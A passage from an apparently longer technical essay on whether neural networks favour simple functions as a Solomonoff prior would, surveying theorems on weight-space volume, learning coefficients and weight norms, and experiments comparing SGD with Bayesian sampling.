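Mingard's transformer result covers labellings of at most 100 inputs, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next words or word fragments in a vast number of contexts. A test at that scale would need another way to estimate very small probabilities, and a complexity measure for functions too large to write out in full. Even a positive result might not explain much of what language models learn. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds to those of random weights.

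## What has been proved about weights, programs and circuits

Theorems can cover functions that are far too rare to find by sampling. Some theorems concern how much of the space of weight settings computes a given function, which the sampling experiments also measure. Others concern how small the weights can be in a network that computes the function. These two measures can rank the same functions differently.

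### A bound that counts all the weight settings

Take a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all the weight settings of one network, with a uniform prior over some range for each weight. Bushnaq proves that this learner can't do much worse than any single setting w*:

learner's total loss ≤ total loss of w* + C + N × ε

Here N is the number of labels and ε is a tolerance we can choose. C is the number of bits needed to locate w*. It equals −log₂ s, where s is the share of all settings whose log-probabilities stay within ε of those of w* for every possible input and label.

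The proof follows the dominance argument for Solomonoff induction. The learner's probability for the whole label sequence is an average over all settings, and settings outside the group around w* contribute at least zero to it. The group makes up a share 2^−C of the settings, and each member assigns the N labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* assigns them. The average is therefore at least 2^−C × 2^(−Nε) times the probability under w*, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

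Suppose one setting in 2⁵⁰⁰ belongs to the group when ε is 0.001 bits. On 100,000 labels, the learner loses at most 500 + 100 = 600 bits more than w*, or 0.006 bits per label. A smaller ε would reduce the 100 but shrink the group, which would raise the 500. The bound holds for every w* and every ε, so we can use whichever choice makes it tightest.

The proof does not require the inputs to come from one fixed distribution. Bushnaq notes that it also works for other priors, such as normally distributed weights. If some inputs will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, we can ignore them when forming the group, which may lower C.

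The bound depends on C, and the theorem doesn't estimate C for any real network. In the tiny network from the first section, one setting in nine copies the input, so C is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. For "always 0", C is 0.8 bits. Nobody can count the settings of a language model in this way. The proof uses no special property of neural networks, so it gives the same kind of guarantee for a badly designed network. Proving a preference for short programs requires a separate argument that functions with short programs have a small C.

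### Swapping programs for networks

*From SLT to AIT* splits this missing argument into two conjectures. According to one, the total loss of a learner that uses programs with limited time and memory exceeds that of a network with any weight setting w* by at most C, plus the bits needed to describe the architecture as a program, plus small terms for rounding. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network to any precision.

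The other conjecture reverses the roles. A Bayesian network would lose at most this much more than any program p that fits within the limits:

length of p + cost of a simulator + N × ε

The complexity of a simulator is the number of bits needed to locate weights that make the network run programs. If both conjectures were true, replacing programs with networks would matter little more than changing the programming language. Step 2 goes from programs to weights, so it depends on the second bound.

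Bushnaq thinks the bound probably fails for arbitrary architectures. His proof treats a network as any family of functions with adjustable numbers, which includes polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave much like random programs. The bound might hold for architectures that can simulate a computer with limited time and memory. Recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, can do this, and so can transformers, the design behind most language models, when they write out intermediate steps. He at first expected this ability to be enough for the bound to hold, but the proof for transformers was harder than he expected.

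Bushnaq attributes the difficulty to reproducing unread bits in a network. A short program leaves some neurons unused, and the weights of these neurons must be free to take any value, as unread bits are. He tried storing each bit of the program in a ReLU neuron and switching off the spare neurons with a large negative constant. This leaves their other weights almost free, but large enough values would switch the neurons back on.

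For example, suppose a spare neuron has one input x, which is 0 or 1, and computes w·x + b, with w and b uniform between −1 and 1. It stays silent on both inputs for 3/8 of the possible values of w and b. Keeping it silent therefore carries a penalty of log₂(8/3), or about 1.4 bits, whereas an unread bit carries none.

His attempted proofs multiply the program's length by a factor greater than 1. If the factor were 3, the bound for a 1,000-bit program would be 3,000 bits plus the bits needed for the simulator. This would still guarantee good predictions given enough data, but the network could rank programs quite differently from the Solomonoff prior. For networks without loops, circuits are the more natural comparison, and the corresponding gap consists of Hänni's two open problems.

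### The learning coefficient

C depends on how much room there is around a setting, and this room shrinks as we lower the tolerance. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how fast it shrinks. A setting is good enough if its average loss, over the distribution that produces the training data, is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. For small ε, the share of all settings that are good enough is roughly proportional to ε^λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/ε). The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. Each time we halve the tolerance, locating a good enough setting takes about λ more bits.

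The table shows four cases with two weights, v and u, that are uniform between −1 and 1.

| Loss above the minimum | Share of settings with loss below ε | λ | Share when ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v² + u² | πε ÷ 4 | 1 | 0.008% |
| v² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1% |
| (v × u)² | ε^(1/2) × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) | 1/2 | 5.6% |
| v⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 10% |

In the first row, both weights matter separately, and λ is half the number of weights, as in ordinary statistical models. In the second row, u has no effect, so only one weight counts. In the third, either weight makes the other irrelevant when it is zero, just as b = −1 made w irrelevant in the tiny network. In the last row, the loss is so flat near its minimum that v counts for less than one ordinary weight. Researchers therefore often read 2λ as the effective number of weights.

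Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner learns faster when λ is smaller. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and some technical conditions hold, the learner's total loss on n examples exceeds that of the best setting of the weights by about λ log₂ n bits. A model with 1,000 weights that all matter separately has λ = 500, so its extra loss over a million examples is about 10,000 bits. If redundancy lowers λ to 50, the extra loss is about 1,000 bits.

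Researchers can also estimate λ near a particular setting of a real network's weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* introduces an estimator and applies it to image models, transformer language models, and networks without activation functions that have up to 100 million weights.

These estimates don't give Bushnaq's C, because λ measures the average loss on the training distribution, while C requires close agreement on every possible input. If training used only outdoor photographs, two settings that agree on all outdoor photographs but disagree on indoor ones count as equally good for λ. Bushnaq asks whether C also grows in proportion to log(1/ε), with its own coefficient. He expects this coefficient to be at least as large as λ, because a solution that works on all inputs also works on the training inputs, but one that works on the training inputs may not work on all inputs.

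Watanabe's formula also describes a limit that real networks may never reach. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* points out that the formula is guaranteed only if the flat directions are exactly flat given unlimited data. For example, if the true loss is v⁴ + 0.000001 × v², the v² term dominates only when the loss is below about 10⁻¹². λ therefore looks like 1/4 until the learner has seen about a trillion examples, although its value in the limit is 1/2.

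### The learning coefficient and the Solomonoff prior

Troiani and Murfet proved a bound on the Solomonoff prior itself that contains λ. Their proof uses the program described earlier, which imitates a Bayesian learner. In one of their examples, the weights fill a square. The program starts with the whole square and prints the first bit using the weights at the square's centre. Before the second bit, it picks one quarter of the square at random, and before the third, it subdivides that quarter in the same way twice more.

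Adding up the probabilities over all the regions approximates the Bayesian learner's average, much as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve. Combining this approximation with dominance and Watanabe's formula gives, for n independent examples,

−log₂ M(data) ≤ total loss of the best setting + λ log₂ n + smaller terms

The smaller terms include a constant for the length of the program, which contains a description of the model but none of the data.

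So if a network can learn the data with a low λ, Solomonoff induction also predicts the data well. This direction is easier to prove because a program can simulate a network. The bound does not imply that a network has a low λ whenever a short program describes the data. λ log₂ n can also be far larger than Solomonoff induction's actual extra loss. If a 1,000-bit program describes the source exactly, the usual error bound limits the extra loss to 1,000 bits. With λ = 50, λ log₂ n passes 1,000 bits after about a million examples and keeps growing. Step 2 infers large volumes of weights from short programs, which this theorem doesn't justify.

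### Is a low learning coefficient a sign of simplicity?

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. The theory's theorems apply to any smooth enough model, including models that generalise badly, because λ depends on how the weights produce the function and not on whether the function is simple. The counterexample is a learner with 15 weights that fits polynomials of degree up to four, in which a more complicated polynomial has a lower λ than a simpler one.

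A learner with two weights is enough to show the effect. Let

f(x) = v³ × x + u × x⁴

and suppose the only training example is f(1) = 1. Every setting with v³ + u = 1 fits, including v = 1 and u = 0, which gives f(x) = x, and v = 0 and u = 1, which gives f(x) = x⁴. Most people would guess x. But v can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 while its cube stays within 0.001 of 0. Near v = 1, it can move by only about 0.0003 in either direction before its cube changes by 0.001. Functions that close to x⁴ therefore take up about 300 times as much of the range of v as functions that close to x. The learning coefficients agree with this count, since λ is 2/3 for x⁴ and 1 for x.

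In the replies to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, defenders of the theory accepted much of this. One of them thought the theory was close to explaining how a model with more weights than examples can generalise at all, but far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. The defender still saw progress, because the theory reduces the open question to why networks have a low λ on natural data. Skalse agreed that this was relevant, but he expects more from studying the parameter-function map directly, as the sampling experiments do.

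Another defender called the polynomial example pathological and expected λ and K to be reasonably well correlated in practice. Skalse believes this too, at least for neural networks. The sampling results for small networks make the correlation plausible, but it has not been proved. Anyone who uses a low λ as evidence of a short program therefore has to show that the correlation holds for the architecture in question.

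### The smallest weights that can run a program

Musat links weights to programs much more tightly by looking for the single weight setting with the smallest weights instead of measuring a volume. His looped transformer, which applies one block of layers repeatedly to a row of symbols, adds a blank position at each step so that it never runs out of memory. After any step it can print a symbol or stop. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ, such as 0.01, up to a fixed maximum. Without this restriction, a single weight could store unlimited information in its decimals.

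The weight norm is the sum of |weight|ᵖ over all the weights, where p = 2 gives the sum of squares. Dividing by δᵖ turns it into units in which a weight of size δ counts as 1. In full, the theorem mentioned earlier is that, for any function that a program can compute on all inputs,

smallest weight norm ÷ δᵖ ≈ K ÷ log₂ K

The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. If K is a million bits, the right side is about 50,000, which suggests that a single weight of size δ can hold about 20 bits. This is possible because the information lies in which weights are non-zero. For example, there are about 2^11,400 ways to fill a 1,000 × 1,000 grid so that exactly 1,000 weights equal δ and the rest equal 0, so each non-zero weight carries about 11.4 bits.

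One half of the proof turns weights into a program. A network with n non-zero weights needs at most about n neurons, because a neuron with no non-zero weights leading into it does nothing and can be deleted. We can describe the network by listing how many non-zero weights each neuron receives, which takes a few bits per weight, and where each weight comes from, which takes about log₂ n bits per weight. Larger weights take more bits to write down, but they also add more to the norm. A program of fixed length can simulate any looped transformer from such a list, so K is at most about n log₂ n. A function with a large K therefore needs many non-zero weights.

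The other half turns a program into weights. Musat writes the program as a pattern of zeros and δs in a square grid of weights. A small circuit moves one pointer along the rows and another along the columns, reads one entry at each step, and copies the program into the transformer's memory. The remaining weights simulate a universal machine that runs the program, and their number is the same for every program. For a program of L bits, the grid has about L ÷ (log₂ L)² rows. The reading circuit needs about 11 weights per row, so its share of the total shrinks towards zero as programs get longer.

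It shrinks very slowly, though. By Musat's formulas, the grid for a million-bit program has about 375,000 non-zero weights, not 50,000. Most weights in the reading circuit also have size 1. If δ is 0.01 and p is 2, one weight of size 1 adds as much to the norm as 10,000 weights of size δ, so the reading circuit contributes over 99% of the combined norm of grid and circuit. A better construction might need less, but the theorem describes the limit of very long programs and gives no accurate figure for programs of realistic length.

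### What the theorem implies for weight decay

Weight decay is a common training technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. In its classic form, it is equivalent to adding a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. The weights that minimize this combined loss balance a good fit against a small norm.

Musat proves that this balance amounts to data compression. We can describe the training data in two parts, using K bits for a function and then −log₂ of the probability that the function gives to the data. Under a prior proportional to 2^−K, the function with the shortest total description also has the highest posterior probability. If the penalty has the right strength, the ratio between the total description length for the function at the best setting and the shortest possible total approaches 1 as the task becomes more complex. The right strength per unit of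 norm is log₂ of the shortest total, or about 20 bits if that total is a million bits. Nobody knows this total in advance, but a rough guess is good enough, because a guess ten times too high raises the penalty per unit only from 20 bits to 23.

This result strongly constrains the total length but only weakly constrains the choice of function. If the shortest total is a million bits, a ratio of 1.01 allows an excess of 10,000 bits. Under the Solomonoff prior, a difference of just 10 bits gives the shorter of two programs about 1,000 times the weight of the longer one. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which of two functions that fit the data has the smaller norm when their programs have similar lengths.

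The theorem also applies only to the global optimum, the best setting over all weights and network widths. No training method can find this setting in general, because the smallest norm for a given output string would give an estimate of K, and no algorithm can estimate K even roughly.

Weight decay can also miss the global optimum when the search looks easy. Among the settings of the two-weight learner that give f(1) = 1, the smallest sum of squares is about 0.87, at v ≈ 0.85 and u ≈ 0.39, which gives the mixture 0.61x + 0.39x⁴. The setting for x⁴ has a sum of 1, but any small change that still fits the data increases the sum, so gentle weight decay will keep training at x⁴ if it gets there.

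Musat derives one guarantee for any looped transformer that fits its training data and stops on every input, regardless of how training found it. With high probability, the network's error rate on new examples is at most its description length in bits divided by the number of training examples. A network with 1,000 non-zero weights of size δ takes about 10,000 bits to describe, ignoring smaller terms, so with a million training examples the bound on its error rate is about 1%. A network with ten billion such weights takes over 300 billion bits, and the bound is useless until the network has been trained on more examples than that. The guarantee requires independent examples from one distribution, so unlike Bushnaq's bound, it doesn't cover a change from outdoor to indoor photographs.

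### Small norms do not make a prior

Even if small weights correspond to short programs, random weights that tend to be small need not behave like random programs. Musat's Proposition 14 shows this for the most direct case, in which every weight of a looped transformer is drawn independently from the same distribution and the number of weights grows without limit. The outcome depends on how many non-zero weights the network has on average.

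If this average also grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. For example, when the average is a million, the chance of fewer than half a million non-zero weights is at most 4 in a million. If the average stays finite, almost every network prints nothing on any input. To print a symbol, the network needs an internal signal with a non-zero weight leading into it and another leading from it to the output. This almost never happens when only a few weights among billions are non-zero. With an average of 100 non-zero weights among a billion, the chance of any output is at most 1 in 50,000.

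The Solomonoff prior, in contrast, gives each short program a fixed share of the total. Small-norm networks therefore can't stand in for short programs when the weights are independent and the network is very wide. But most large-norm networks might still compute simple functions, just as most long strings run short programs in the argument from unread bits. Musat leaves this possibility open. The networks in the sampling experiments generally had no zero weights, and simple functions were still common. Proposition 14 therefore rules out one way to prove step 2 but doesn't show that step 2 is false.

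He also explains why we can't define a prior that falls exponentially with the smallest norm. Roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions have a shortest program of about 1,000 bits, but their smallest norm is only about 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 units. If each had a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the weights would add up to 2⁹⁰⁰, but a prior can't exceed 1 in total. With a base larger than 2, the same problem occurs for longer programs.

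### Circuits and purpose-built codes

Musat's theorem applies only to networks with a loop. For other networks he refers to Jacot (2025), *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, which he considers very close to his own work. By Musat's account, Jacot studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the signal it receives. Jacot gives upper and lower bounds relating the smallest weight norm of a residual network that approximates any given real-valued function to the size of the smallest Boolean circuit that approximates the same function. Musat also cites a result by Mingard and colleagues for two-layer networks whose weights are −1, 0 or 1, which uses the length of the disjunctive normal form mentioned earlier instead of circuit size.

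Parity shows how much these measures differ. It has a short program and a fairly small circuit, but its disjunctive normal form needs 2⁹⁹⁹ terms for 1,000 bits. Whether parity is simple for a network therefore depends on the architecture. The results support Hänni's preference for circuits when a network runs once from input to output, but favour programs when it runs in a loop. They don't make circuit size reliable for ranking two similar functions, because the gap between the upper and lower bounds on a function's circuit size can be larger than the difference between the two functions' sizes.

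In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw and colleagues (2026) deliberately choose a prior that connects weights to programs. According to Musat, they use the fact that transformers can run any program to give each set of weights a probability based on the program complexity of its function. From this they construct codes for transformers whose length is asymptotically optimal, and they propose a training objective that might find transformers of low complexity. So engineers could try to give a network a bias towards short programs, but this doesn't show that networks trained in the usual way already have one.

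### The path of training

None of these theorems covers the path that training takes, although the result of gradient descent can depend on where it starts. Bushnaq's learner averages over all weight settings, and Musat compares the best settings.

Gradient descent can train the two-weight learner by taking very small steps that reduce the squared error on f(1) = 1. If it starts at v = 0.1 and u = 0.1, a small change in u initially affects f(1) about 33 times as much as the same change in v, because the slope of v³ at 0.1 is only 0.03. Gradient descent therefore changes almost only u, and it ends at about 0.003x + 0.997x⁴. If it starts at v = 0.8 and u = 0 instead, v³ has a slope of 1.92, so v moves faster than u and the result is about 0.93x + 0.07x⁴. Counting weight settings favours x⁴ and minimising the norm favours a mixture, but gradient descent can end close to either x or x⁴, depending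 on where it starts.

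## Does gradient descent choose solutions as Bayesian sampling would?

Gradient descent took the two-weight learner close to x or close to x⁴, depending on the starting weights. Training could still be described as Bayesian, because random draws from a posterior also differ from one another. Step 3 requires only that training reaches each function about as often, over many random starts, as Bayesian sampling would.

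### The hypothesis, and a case where it is exact

Fix an architecture and a training set. Let P_B(f) be the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f, given that they fit the training data. Let P_SGD(f) be the probability that SGD ends at f when it starts from random weights. The hypothesis is that

P_SGD(f) ≈ P_B(f)

Among the functions that fit the data, P_B(f) is proportional to the weight prior. If the hypothesis is true, the prior's preference for simple functions carries over to trained networks. *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* (Louis, 2025) distinguishes the claim that the parameter-function map favours simple functions from the claim that SGD and the loss function add only small corrections to that preference.

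For linear models the match can be exact. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, its output is a + b, and the only training example requires an output of 1. Suppose also that the initialization and the prior are the same, with a and b drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Gradient descent on the squared error changes a and b by equal amounts, so a − b keeps its starting value while a + b moves to 1. Bayesian conditioning on a + b = 1 also leaves the distribution of a − b unchanged, because the sum and the difference are independent. Both methods therefore give the same distribution of solutions. This argument fails for the two-weight learner, because v enters as a cube and its steps therefore depend on its current value. Real networks are also nonlinear in their weights, so researchers have to measure how well the two distributions agree.

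### Estimating the two probabilities

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) estimated P_SGD by training a network between 10,000 and a million times and counting how often each function appeared. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left no training errors. Two trained networks almost never agree on every input, so they counted two functions as the same if they gave the same labels to a small test set, usually 100 images with two possible labels. That still leaves 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

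Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 images would take far too long, so the paper estimated P_B with a neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). A random network's output is a sum of many small terms, so its outputs on any set of inputs approach a joint normal distribution as the hidden layers become wider. The architecture determines how strongly the outputs for each pair of inputs correlate. A table of these correlations, called the kernel, is enough to calculate the posterior without drawing any weights.

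For example, suppose the outputs on two images each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If the training data fix the first output at +1, the second has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the probability that it is positive is about 98%. With a correlation of 0.5, that probability falls to 72%.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximates training itself. In extremely wide networks with suitably scaled weights and tiny training steps, each weight moves so little that the output changes almost linearly with the weights. Correcting the output on one input also changes the output on others, and in this setting the strength of that effect stays fixed throughout training. The NTK gives this strength for each pair of inputs, and researchers can use it to calculate where gradient descent will end without training the network.

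### Where the two probabilities agree

In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images and drew a million samples from the NNGP posterior. On average, the trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the test images and the posterior samples mislabelled 1.61%.

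The two methods also gave individual labellings similar probabilities. A few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two estimates for a labelling typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 labellings that both methods found covered 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. This is close agreement, given that an average labelling has a posterior probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

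Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing, a recurrent network trained on film reviews, and networks trained on a small data set of radar signals from the ionosphere. Other optimisers, such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, gave broadly similar results. The correlation tightened as the number of training digits rose from 1,000 to 20,000.

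The tangent kernel matched SGD less well than random sampling did, although it is meant to describe gradient descent. The labellings it produced covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs. Mingard and colleagues suspected the kernel's infinitely small training steps were the reason.

One proposed explanation for the agreement between SGD and Bayesian sampling is that functions differ so much in prior probability. If one function occupies a trillion times as much of the weight space as another, training will probably reach it more often, even if the path of training favours the second by a factor of a thousand. The agreement should therefore weaken when the posterior is less concentrated. It did when 20% of the training labels were randomised, with an average test error of 5.8% for the posterior samples and 13.4% for the trained networks. SGD found nearly all the labellings common in the posterior,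 but about 76% of its runs ended in labellings that the posterior sample did not contain.

The test also can't distinguish functions that differ only outside the 100 test images. A network that behaves unusually on a rare kind of input counts as identical to one that doesn't, as long as both give the test images the same labels. The experiments therefore support the hypothesis for typical inputs but provide no direct evidence about inputs unlike the test set.

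### Batch size and learning rate

The posterior doesn't depend on batch size (the number of examples SGD uses for each step) or learning rate (which sets the size of the steps), so any effect of these settings on the final function is a departure from P_B. With Adam and log loss on the digits, test error rose from 1.13% at a batch size of 32 to 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 reduced test error to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches reduced test error instead.

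Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects. That is fair if the question is why a network generalises at all, since guessing would give an error of 50%. But with the same prior and training data, the largest of these errors is more than twice the smallest. An argument about whether a network will learn a particular uncommon function may depend on differences of this size.

### Training without gradients

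In 2023 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly by replacing SGD with "guess and check". They drew random weights until a network fitted the training data, which is Bayesian sampling with no infinite-width approximation. The method works only for tiny training sets. Labels guessed at random would match 16 two-class examples once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 examples once in about 4 billion. Chiang and colleagues reported that the guessed networks generalised about as well as trained ones with a similar normalised loss, and concluded that SGD's bias was a secondary effect.

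In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced much of this agreement to the starting weights. They repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD reached a test accuracy of 83.6% and guess and check reached 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners use, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check hardly changed.

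Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD effectively stops. With smaller weights, SGD keeps going and increases the margin, roughly how far an image must move before its label changes. Guess and check doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number doesn't change which label a ReLU network gives.

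Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted all the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. SGD therefore favored some solutions over others that a posterior based only on correct labels treats as equally good fits.

This suggests that the NNGP experiments may have come out differently partly because they used a stricter definition of fitting the data. In their main comparison, Mingard and colleagues used squared error, so their posterior required training outputs near +1 or −1, whereas guess and check requires only the right sign. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the second output is positive with a probability of 98% if the first equals +1, but 86% if we know only that the first is positive. The training sets also differed in size, 16 images against 10,000, so the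 experiments don't isolate the effect of the definition.

Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of the networks. Wider networks generalised better when trained by SGD, but width made little difference to guess and check, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers generally made guess and check generalise worse, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They limit this conclusion to small training sets.

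### What theory says about random guessing

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess and check can be much worse than gradient descent. They studied matrix factorisation, in which a learner must recover a grid of numbers from partial information by writing it as a product of weight matrices. The true grid has low rank, meaning its rows are combinations of only a few patterns. For example, if a two-by-two grid has rows (1, 2) and (2, ?) and both follow one pattern, the missing number is 4.

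With very wide random weight matrices, the entries of the product behave almost like independent normal variables, so knowing three of them gives practically no information about the fourth. Alexander and colleagues prove that, as width grows, guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the training data. Their theorem covers linear networks and those with antisymmetric activation functions such as tanh, for which negating the input negates the output. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent from small starting weights can recover such grids under suitable conditions.

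They also prove the opposite result for depth. In linear networks with normalised weights, guess and check generalises better as layers are added, and perfectly in the limit. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, however, depth made random guessing worse, so neither result gives a general rule about depth.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give a more favourable guarantee for random guessing in ReLU networks. Suppose a network of width w and depth d can explain the data, and the learner draws uniformly from all the settings of a larger network, of width W and depth D, that fit the training examples. Each weight lies within a fixed range. With n examples, the error rate is at most about

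w × d × W × D ÷ n

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The proof builds many large networks that behave like the small one. Together these occupy far more of the weight space than networks that fit the training examples but generalise badly.

If w is 10, d is 3, W is 1,000 and D is 10, the product is 300,000, while the larger network has about nine million weights. Random guessing can therefore generalise from far fewer examples than there are weights. The guarantee is much weaker when a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong. The bound is then roughly W times that fraction, so at a width of 1,000 it is useless unless fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong.

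This guarantee is evidence that networks can generalise without gradient descent, but not that SGD selects functions in the same proportions as random guessing. Two learners can both have an error rate of 2% but make their errors on different inputs.

### Sampling with noise, and cold posteriors

Other researchers have studied whether the noise in SGD makes it act like a Bayesian sampler. They compare it to Langevin dynamics, which takes small gradient steps and adds random noise of equal strength in all directions. If Langevin dynamics runs for long enough, it visits weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. SGD is noisy too, because it estimates each gradient from a small batch of data. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) shows that SGD would behave like Langevin dynamics if its noise had the same strength in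 every direction and didn't change as the weights moved. But in real networks the noise is stronger in some directions than in others.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) analyses SGD with a constant learning rate. SGD first moves towards an optimum and then bounces around near it. With the right settings, the points it visits there approximate samples from the posterior in that neighbourhood. The analysis doesn't determine how likely SGD is to reach that optimum rather than another, which is what matters for step 3.

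Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, compared predictions from the posterior with those of networks trained by SGD. They carefully sampled the posterior of a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 photographs and a recurrent network for film reviews. The posterior made systematically worse predictions than SGD, but it improved considerably when they made it "cold" by raising its probabilities to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1, and rescaling them. This strengthens the preference for the settings that were already most probable. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, two settings with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 end up with about 0.98 and 0.02.

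Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, disputed the conclusion. Using a sampling method that needs more computation, they found that the ordinary posterior, at T = 1, predicted better than SGD on the same two tasks. On the film reviews it also beat the combined predictions of 50 separately trained networks. They named data augmentation as the main cause of the cold posterior effect, which they did not observe without it. Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirror images, and has no simple counterpart in the Bayesian formula.

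Later work found several causes. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with augmentation alone, with a change of prior alone, and with curation (selecting examples with clear labels) alone. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) adds that the conditions that produce the effect are hard to identify. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), the effect occurs only when the ordinary posterior underfits, or fits the data too loosely.

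Neither side's results show that SGD samples from the posterior, because the two differ whether the posterior predicts better or worse than SGD. Part of the difference comes from averaging, since the posterior combines the predictions of many networks while SGD produces one. The comparison with 50 trained networks largely removes the advantage of averaging, but a gap remains. However, a gap in accuracy doesn't measure how much SGD and the posterior differ in the probability they give each function, so the cold posterior debate is only indirect evidence about step 3.

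### When training changes the features

The last layer of a network takes a weighted sum of the features computed by the earlier layers. The NNGP approximation treats these features as effectively random and fixed, and it stays accurate if training changes them only slightly. Mingard concludes in his thesis that the agreement with SGD requires the weights in all but the last layer to stay close to their starting values, as they do in very wide networks with standard scaling.

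Feature learning can change the result substantially. In one experiment on handwritten digits, a convolutional network with frozen random features needed about 1,000 of them to fit the training data, but 20 were enough when training could change the features. Networks with narrow last layers may therefore have to learn new features just to fit their data.

Mingard repeated the comparison between the posterior and the optimiser with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Their overall accuracies were within 1.4 percentage points of each other, but their probabilities were much more weakly correlated than on the digits. They also failed on different images. The posterior samples mislabelled two of the images about 75% of the time, while the trained networks mislabelled them about 5% of the time. He takes this as a sign that the optimiser learned features that the prior doesn't capture, and concludes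 that the prior isn't enough to explain generalisation in this case.

Trained networks also differ from posterior samples when the starting weights are large. For five-layer tanh networks on digits, both had errors below 0.3% when the starting weights were small (σ_w = 1). With larger starting weights (σ_w = 5), the posterior samples had an error of 41%, but the trained networks only 9.8%. Mingard found that training had produced something close to the average of the posterior instead of a random sample from it.

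The earlier example shows how this can happen. If the two outputs have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, and the training data still fix the first at +1, the second still has a mean of 0.9. But its standard deviation is now about 2.2, so a random sample is positive only 66% of the time, while a learner that finds the mean always gives a positive answer.

Weight decay also moves training away from the original weight prior. In Mingard's simplified network, it led to solutions with small weights, which have little probability under the prior, and this greatly improved generalisation on simple parity functions. A Bayesian description of that network still worked, but it had to include the penalty on large weights because the distribution of starting weights was no longer enough to predict the result.

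### Path dependence

Training is path dependent when the function it reaches depends on the route it takes through the weights, which can vary with the starting weights, the order of the examples or the step size. Two runs on the same data can then reach different functions. In the main experiment on digits, about half of the runs reached the most common labelling, so two independent runs would both reach it only about a quarter of the time. Bayesian samples varied about as much. A prior can therefore give the right probabilities even when it can't predict the result of a single run.

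Path dependence is a problem for an argument from the prior when the route training takes changes the probability of reaching each solution. In the experiment with 16 digits, changing the scale of the starting weights left the prior over labellings the same but raised SGD's accuracy from 83.6% to 96.3%. No argument that uses only this prior can predict that improvement. The exact starting weights can matter less than their scale. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from random networks that already fitted the data, it reached about the same accuracies and margins as it did from ordinary starting weights.

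A strong enough preference in the prior can survive some path dependence. Suppose training changes the probability of any function by at most a factor of ten, roughly as in the main experiment on digits. The ratio between two functions' probabilities can then change by at most a factor of 100. A preference of a million to one in the prior would remain at least 10,000 to one after training, but a preference of 20 to one could be reversed.

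So far, step 3 is well supported for wide networks that start with ordinary weights, change their features little during training and learn from thousands of correctly labelled examples. Even for these networks, the evidence covers only common functions and typical inputs. The evidence is much weaker when networks learn new features, labels are noisy or training sets are very small. None of these experiments tests a large language model.

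The evidence is also weak for a property that many individually rare functions share. No experiment can measure their probabilities one by one, and small changes to each can add up to a large change in their total. With the partly random labels, for example, most runs of SGD ended in labellings too rare to appear in the posterior sample.

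## Which simple solutions can gradient descent find?

Given enough time, Bayesian sampling finds every function that has a positive prior and fits the data. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can fail to find a simple function that fits the data perfectly. The clearest example is a version of the parity problem.

### Finding a hidden subset

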